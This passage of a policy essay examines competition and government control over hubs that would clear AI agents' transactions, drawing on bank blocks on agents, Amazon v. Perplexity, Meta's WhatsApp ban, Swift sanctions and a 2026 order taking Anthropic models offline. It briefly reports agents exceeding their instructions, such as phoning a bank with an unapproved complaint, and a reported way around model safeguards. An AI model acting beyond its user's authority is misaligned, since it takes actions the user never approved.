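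Agent developers could end up in the same position because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose membership of a hub costs every developer $300,000 a year in audits, security tests and legal work, and a developer earns 20 cents per transaction before that cost. Membership costs a developer with 100 million transactions a year 0.3 cents per transaction. It costs a developer with one million transactions 30 cents per transaction, which turns a profit of $200,000 into a loss of $100,000. A developer would need 1.5 million transactions a year to break even.

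The small developer could instead send its transactions through the large one's membership. At a fee of 10 cents each, the small developer would keep $100,000. But the large developer would earn just as much by refusing if half of the small developer's customers switched to its own agents. If it expected to win more than half, it would do better to refuse or charge more.

A cheaper class of membership would reduce this dependence. If a $50,000 check were enough for agents that can spend only small sums, the break-even point would fall to 250,000 transactions, and the small developer could join directly and keep $150,000. The hub would also have to cap those agents' combined spending.

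### Owning the market and the clearinghouse

CME owns both its futures exchange and the clearinghouse behind it. A rival exchange that lists a similar contract normally has to clear it elsewhere, so traders can't net the new positions against those they already hold at CME. This may keep them at CME even if the rival charges less.

In US equity options, by contrast, more than a dozen exchanges send their trades to the Options Clearing Corporation, which several of them own. A trader can buy an option on one exchange and sell the same option on another, and the two positions cancel. A new exchange can therefore compete on fees from its first day. Shared clearing doesn't open every product to competition, though. Cboe has an exclusive licence for options on the S&P 500 index, so other exchanges can't list them.

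The EU tried to open up exchange-traded derivatives by law. Rules passed in 2014 would have required CCPs to clear trades from rival exchanges, and exchanges to send trades to rival CCPs. Lawmakers postponed these requirements for exchange-traded derivatives, then abolished them in 2024. Opponents mainly argued that exchanges would invest less in new contracts if rivals could share the benefits without paying to develop them.

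That argument is weaker for a mandatory hub because the law would guarantee it customers, while an exchange that creates a contract risks finding none. A hub that also sold agents, as assistant companies with their own checkouts do, would gain the most from making its rivals' connections slow or expensive.

### Banks against outside agents

Agents already face gatekeepers of this kind, even without a mandate. In October 2026 several large US banks announced limits on agents that log in with a customer's own password. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup block them. Wells Fargo allows them at the customer's risk, under terms that treat anything an agent does as authorised. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* relays a 22 October Reuters report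 in which two people familiar with the matter confirmed such restrictions. Neither Reuters nor Axios, which broke the story, had confirmed that any customer lost money.

The banks argue that an agent with a customer's password has all the customer's powers and no limits of its own, and that the bank can't tell from its records which of them acted. Some agents seem to have exceeded their instructions, for instance by phoning a bank with a complaint the customer had not approved.

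David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that most of this activity came from customers who had chosen to share their passwords. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that he wants banks to support such agents but would accept read-only access, and that he urged caution about letting agents move money. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, because the banks that block password logins generally let approved services read account data.

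The banks also have a commercial reason to stop agents from moving money. National Law Review cites a warning that agents could move household savings from checking accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $10,000 would earn at least $330 a year instead of about $10. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

A transfer to a customer's own account at another bank carries less risk of theft than most payments, but the sending bank loses the deposit. A bank that let agents make these transfers, with their own credentials and a daily limit, would show that security was its main concern.

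No court had ruled on the blocks by early November, when *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026) reported that lawyers expected litigation. The terms of access also depend on an unfinished regulation. In 2024 the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, required banks to share customers' data with authorised third parties for free, but a court blocked enforcement. *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in August that the regulator was moving to lift the ban on fees. Experts cited in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) said that either banks or financial technology companies will probably sue, depending on how the regulator treats fees.

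### Amazon against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop on Amazon using the customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued in November 2025 under a federal law against computer hacking. It argued that the assistant was a security risk and that Perplexity's servers, which tell the assistant where to click, were entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. Perplexity answered that the customer was using a tool, much like any other browser. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's claim that Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising. Amazon also has its own shopping agents.

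A central complaint from Amazon was that Perplexity's Comet browser did not announce when an agent was in control. Perplexity's refusal to identify the agent made it harder to hold to account, but identifying it would have let Amazon, a competitor, block it.

A judge barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon in March 2026, and an appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) reasoned for the court that Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The browser on the customer's computer loads the page, and the assistant sends screenshots of it to Perplexity and receives instructions. The customer, rather than Perplexity, therefore "accesses" Amazon under the law. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked for a rehearing by the full court. The court left the ruling in place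 in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision does not oblige Amazon to admit agents. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* notes that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it, and that platforms can still try to keep agents out through their terms of service or technical blocks. The reasoning also depends on how Comet works, so a court could rule differently on an assistant built another way. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that a judge had cut parts of Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims over the assistant for iPhones and iPads proceed.

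### Meta's terms for WhatsApp

Meta banned rival general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp from 15 January 2026, leaving only its own. Businesses could still use AI for customer service and other support. In February the European Commission, the EU's competition enforcer, reached the preliminary view that Meta was abusing a dominant position. AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots* reports Meta's reply that people could find assistants in app stores, on websites and elsewhere. The Commission's case does not cover Italy, which has its own investigation.

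Meta then offered to readmit rivals for a fee. The Commission found the fee so high that it still shut rivals out in practice, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored* (2026). On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier free access until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta said it would appeal. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes Meta's complaint that some of the world's largest companies would get free use of a product that European businesses pay for.

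The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission also rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion. The order is temporary, and the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

Even this fast-track order came nearly five months after the ban. A developer that had to make all its sales through a mandatory hub might not survive that long, so a mandate should set a deadline for admission decisions and let a regulator grant provisional access during an appeal.

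### Would a clearinghouse become a platform?

Kapoor and colleagues want competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking users' agents. They also claim that a clearinghouse with a single function would not become a platform itself. This claim has some merit, because a clearinghouse that sold no goods, showed no advertising and ran no agents would have less reason than Amazon to turn a shopping agent away.

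But the paper also classifies intermediaries by whether they represent one side or go between both, whose interests they serve, and how far they determine what the two sides can do, which is a better test than the number of functions they perform. Today's platforms go between both sides, serve their own interests, and set the terms. A clearinghouse would necessarily go between both sides, and if agents needed its credential to transact, it would also determine who could deal with whom. Whether it served its own interests would depend on its owners and its fees. A clearinghouse with a single function could therefore have much of a platform's power.

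Reputation would add to a hub's power to raise fees. Suppose a team of agents has a good record at one hub and would earn $150 less per job for its first 100 jobs at a rival, so moving would cost it $15,000. If the team expects to do 500 more jobs, its current hub can raise the fee by almost $30 a job before the team gains by leaving. If the team could take its record with it, the hub would lose most of that power. If the law allowed only one hub, the fee could rise until it took nearly all of the team's profit.

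If a hub controlled identity, a dispute with it would be more dangerous for a developer, because the hub could stop all of the developer's agents at once by withdrawing one credential. The claim that clearinghouses would not become platforms is therefore plausible for a hub that checks orders, uses credentials issued by others, keeps no private ratings and has competitors, but it fails for a mandatory hub that controls identity, reputation and fees.

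### Remedies

If a hub published admission criteria tied to risk, a developer would at least know what it had to fix. It would also be easier to spot requirements that demand more than the risk justifies, such as LCH's requirement that members hold a $1 trillion portfolio, which excluded firms that could have cleared small positions safely. Developers also need a way to appeal to someone outside the hub, because the hub can apply a vague test such as "adequate security" more strictly to a competitor.

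A ban on discrimination does little without control of fees, as Meta's offer to readmit rivals showed. A regulator could tie fees to the hub's costs. If the hub spends $10 million a year on 500 million transactions, a fee of 2 cents each would cover its costs, and a small addition could pay for investment. The hub might then inflate its costs, so the regulator would have to audit them. A flat fee per transaction would be easier on small developers than a large annual charge.

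If the hub's owner has no agents of its own, it has no motive to favour them, but it can still overcharge everyone if there is no competing hub. A hub owned by its users is less likely to overcharge, since the owners pay the fees, but existing members may want to keep newcomers out. LCH was largely owned by its users when it set its $5 billion membership requirement. A user-owned hub would therefore need board seats for small developers and for the people whose agents use it. A government-owned hub would also have less reason to overcharge, but the government would then decide who may connect.

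For a single mandatory hub, the most important safeguards are a ban on the hub running its own agents, portable performance records, regulated fees and a right of appeal to someone outside the hub. Where several hubs compete and developers can move their records, regulators could leave fees to the market and concentrate on the admission criteria.

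## Governments' use of hubs to exclude and to watch

An outside appeal can protect a developer from a hub's owner, but it is little help if a government orders the hub to shut the developer out. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states gain this power from networks that businesses built for their own convenience. A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or deny others access to the hub (the chokepoint effect).

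A state can use a network to exclude or watch others only if the network depends so heavily on a few hubs that users can't easily go around them. The state also needs legal or physical control of those hubs, alone or with allies, and domestic laws and agencies that let it use that control. The oil market offers no such control, because buyers can choose among many suppliers. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could use the internet to watch but not to exclude. Its intelligence agencies collected data on a huge scale from American companies, but it had no comparable legal means of making those companies cut other countries off. Successive governments also believed that an open internet served American interests.

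### Banks cut off from Swift

Swift is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a system owned by the New York bank now called Citibank. By about 2000, nearly every large financial institution used Swift.

In early 2012 a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have let the government punish Swift for serving Iranian banks. The EU, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, then banned Swift from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. Swift disconnected them and reconnected many in 2016 after Iran agreed to limit the programme.

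Swift is incorporated in Belgium, which requires it to obey EU rules but did not protect it from American pressure. Swift says it can't choose whose sanctions to follow. In November 2018, when the United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran and was threatening Swift with sanctions, Swift again suspended some Iranian banks, although the EU opposed this. Swift says it did so to protect the stability of the financial system.

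Zhou (2022), writing for Australia's parliament, repeats an estimate that the first Swift ban cost Iran half its oil export revenue and 30% of its foreign trade. The EU also stopped importing Iranian oil in 2012, so the ban can't account for all of these losses.

The evidence on Russia is better. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU ordered Swift to disconnect seven Russian banks, and Swift did so on 12 March 2022 (Swift, 2022). The number later rose to ten. Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024), in *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, compared sanctioned and unsanctioned Russian banks' payments through TARGET2, then the main euro payment system. Disconnection from Swift reduced a bank's payments by about 99.9%, with most of the fall coming between the announcement and the disconnection. Milder sanctions in 2014, which mainly stopped banks from raising money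 in the EU, had reduced payments by 50–59%.

These figures cover only euro payments, and customers of the disconnected banks could move to other banks, but those banks lost connections too. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* tracks correspondent banks, which make foreign payments for other banks. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the share of sanctioned banks with a dollar correspondent fell from 87% to 28%. Those that kept one generally needed longer chains of banks to reach their main trading partners, which probably made payments slower and more expensive. In Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar, unsanctioned banks also lost dollar and euro connections, probably because foreign banks thought them too risky.

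This caution may do more damage than the orders themselves. In a draft paper, Jiao finds that Russian imports from the EU and the United States fell by 24.2% after the first round of Swift bans and by a further 36.7% after the second. The largest fall, 48.8%, followed the withdrawal of Western banks. Export bans and other sanctions came at around the same time, so the causes are hard to separate. If a government excluded a few agents from one country, sellers might likewise refuse all agents from that country.

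### Coercion and its side effects

A country can be cut off from most of its payments and still not change its policy. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, argues that control of a hub makes governments more likely to attempt coercion, because they need fewer allies and lose less themselves, but no more likely to succeed. American financial sanctions had won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, though the threat of sanctions had worked on European allies.

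Drezner also warns that not every network gives governments this power. They have had less success with energy and transport networks, where a state often runs the network and potential users are warier of joining than they would be if it were private. A private company could therefore attract users to an agent hub more easily than a government could, and the government could still take advantage of the hub later.

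Users can also build alternatives. According to IESE Insight, Russia's central bank began developing a messaging system in 2014, when the country was threatened with exclusion from Swift, and China launched a payment system in 2015. So far the effect has been mostly local. In Belarus, the yuan offered the shortest payment route to almost no foreign banks in 2021 and to about 20% of them in 2025. Outside the four heavily sanctioned countries, the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point. Interest.co.nz points out that a domestic system lacks the worldwide reach that makes Swift valuable.

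Agents could leave a hub faster than banks can leave Swift, because a second wallet costs little and most purchases don't involve a long contract that would have to be moved. Such departures would make the hub less useful for safety. Suppose a hub catches 80% of bad orders, and a fifth of all orders then move to routes with no checks. If bad orders move at the same rate as the rest, the hub catches only 64% of them, and it catches fewer if the worst agents leave first.

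### Swift's records

Governments were interested in Swift's records long before they asked it to exclude anyone. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for access. Swift refused, arguing that it was like a telephone company and that the authorities should ask the banks.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed Swift's data to trace terrorists' money. Swift kept a copy of its records in Virginia, which made the demand especially hard to resist. The programme remained secret until the *New York Times* revealed it in 2006.

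Some European politicians objected to the transfers on privacy grounds. The United States lobbied hard to continue them, and a later agreement with the EU allowed them. Farrell and Newman conclude that the dominant group in EU politics quietly approved, as long as the Americans shared what they found. The European Commission judged the programme important and efficient in fighting terrorism, but EU governments were receiving some of the results.

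A hub for agents might likewise keep a backup in another country to guard against outages. That country's government could then demand the records.

### Why ICANN refused Ukraine

On 28 February 2022, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, to sanction Russia by revoking Russian domains such as .ru and shutting down some of the servers in Russia that support the domain system. ICANN's chief executive, Marby (2022), refused two days later, stating that ICANN has "no sanction-levying authority" (quoted in Digital Watch, *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*).

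Swift also describes itself as neutral and without authority to decide on sanctions, so a commitment to neutrality doesn't explain why it and ICANN acted differently. The EU had legal power over Swift and gave it an order, while Ukraine could only ask ICANN to act. Swift could also disconnect particular banks and leave the rest connected, whereas revoking .ru would have affected Russian hospitals and opponents of the war as well as the government.

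It is therefore unclear how ICANN would respond to a binding order. It is a California corporation, and until 2016 a contract gave the US government an implicit veto over it. Engadget's *ICANN says it won't kick Russia off the internet* quotes Marby as arguing that nobody can control the internet or shut it down. His argument is more convincing for the internet as a whole than for the domain names ICANN coordinates.

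Ukraine also had to approach more than one organisation. It asked RIPE NCC, a separate registry, to withdraw Russian internet addresses. Curran, the head of the equivalent American registry, noted in a message, *ICANN Response* (2022), that RIPE NCC appeared to have restated its existing position on such disputes.

### An AI service switched off in an evening

In 2026 the US government found a legal way to cut foreigners off from an online service. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026) reports that the order came at 5:21 p.m. and covered the company's own foreign employees. According to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't separate foreigners from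 Americans in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had gone on general release only that week.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department relied on export law, taking the novel position that giving someone access to a model counts as an export. Officials needed only a new reading of existing law, although Farrell and Newman had warned that a country's institutions can be slow to change.

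The department reportedly acted after a US company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit software flaws. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, and that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger. But it also said that the letter gave no details of the government's concern, which made the order hard to contest.

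Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Without published reasons for the June order, outsiders can't rule out retaliation, but the dispute doesn't show that it was the motive.

Two weeks later the commerce secretary exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. On the same day, at the government's request, another developer released new models to a small group of partners first.

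Any agent that ran on Fable 5 would have stopped unless its owner could switch it to another model, even though no agent hub was involved. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online.

### Where a government could stop an agent

Several companies that agents already depend on, including Visa, Mastercard, Google, Coinbase and Circle, are American, so the US government has legal authority over much of this market even when the buyer and seller are elsewhere. The table shows the likely effects if an operator obeyed an order against one agent.

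| Operator | Records a government could demand | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Card network | The agent's identity and card purchases | It can't use that network but may have other ways to pay |
| Stablecoin issuer | Customers' accounts (transfers are often public already) | It can't spend coins at the frozen address |
| AI model provider | Possibly the agent's instructions and answers | It stops until its owner finds another model |
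| Single mandatory hub | Every transaction the hub handles | It can't legally make any transaction the mandate covers |

Today, withdrawing one credential would rarely stop an agent everywhere. A mandatory hub would change that, and links between hubs could too. If linked hubs automatically enforced one another's expulsions, one government's order to expel an agent would take effect at all of them. A hub could instead suspend the agent's new high-value orders while it reviewed the reason for the expulsion.

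### The case for letting governments intervene

Quick exclusion can prevent a lot of harm. Suppose a fraudulent agent takes $200 a minute from shops. It would take $36,000 if investigators needed three hours to warn the shops one by one, but only $2,000 if a hub could stop it in ten minutes. A hub could also enforce sanctions more consistently than thousands of small sellers, many of which couldn't identify the person behind an agent.

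Anthropic objected to how the government acted in June, but it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe AI deployments if they follow a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

The same speed makes mistakes more harmful. After one letter, a company's customers worldwide lost access to its best models within hours, though the stated target was foreign nationals. *License To Model* warns that businesses outside the United States now have to consider that they could lose AI tools they rely on. They would lose more if they were cut off from a hub that carried all their agents' purchases. The Anthropic case also suggests that a company could report a rival's agents as dangerous and have a government remove them before anyone tested the claim.

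### Safeguards

A government should normally need a court order to exclude a principal or obtain its records. Courts are too slow for some emergencies, so officials could be allowed to suspend an agent for 72 hours, after which the suspension would end unless a judge extended it. Without a time limit, any delay harms the excluded company. When Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's measures, one judge blocked a wider ban on government use of its models, but in April an appeals court refused to pause the supply-chain label.

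Courts may also protect some users better than others. US surveillance law treats Americans' data differently from foreigners' data, and most users of a worldwide hub would be foreigners to the government with power over it. The law should therefore give a hub's foreign users the same right as domestic users to challenge an order.

Keeping fewer records is a better defence against surveillance, because a hub can't hand over records it doesn't have. If the full exchanges between agents stay with the companies, a government would have to ask each company for them. The hub should also encrypt data moving between its own sites. US intelligence agencies once tapped the links Google used to synchronise data between countries, without the company's knowledge.

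But a hub that keeps fewer records may have to exclude more principals than an order requires. Anthropic might have kept serving Americans if it had known which customers were American. A hub that recorded every principal's nationality could exclude only those covered by such an order, but it would also give governments a list of whom to exclude. The hub could avoid keeping that list by asking principals to prove their nationality only when an order required it, if the government allowed enough time.

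Multinational governance has given Swift's users limited protection from exclusion. Swift has about 2,400 shareholders from around the world, and the central banks of the large Western economies and Japan oversee it. A wider forum set up in 2012 included the central banks of Russia and China. The EU was still able to order Swift to disconnect Russian banks, because the overseers deal mainly with security and reliability and cannot veto sanctions. A treaty limiting the grounds for exclusion would protect a hub's users better than an international board would, though governments might ignore the treaty in a crisis.

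Splitting control is more promising. Suppose three authorities in different countries each hold a key, and the hub excludes an agent only if at least two of them agree. If each authority decides independently and would approve 5% of unjustified requests, at least two would approve 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The arrangement can also act quickly. If each authority independently answers a genuine emergency in time 90% of the time, at least two do so 97.2% of the time. But close allies seldom decide independently, and the government of the country where the hub keeps its computers could still order the staff to bypass the keys.

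The right to move to another hub helps only if the second hub is beyond the first government's reach and willing to accept the user. Sanctioned banks lost correspondents even in countries that had not sanctioned them, and some lost both dollar and yuan correspondents. An excluded company may therefore find no hub that will take it. Unless a court has frozen its money, the law should at least let it pay for goods it has already received and collect what others owe it, so that an order against it doesn't also harm those that dealt with it in good faith.
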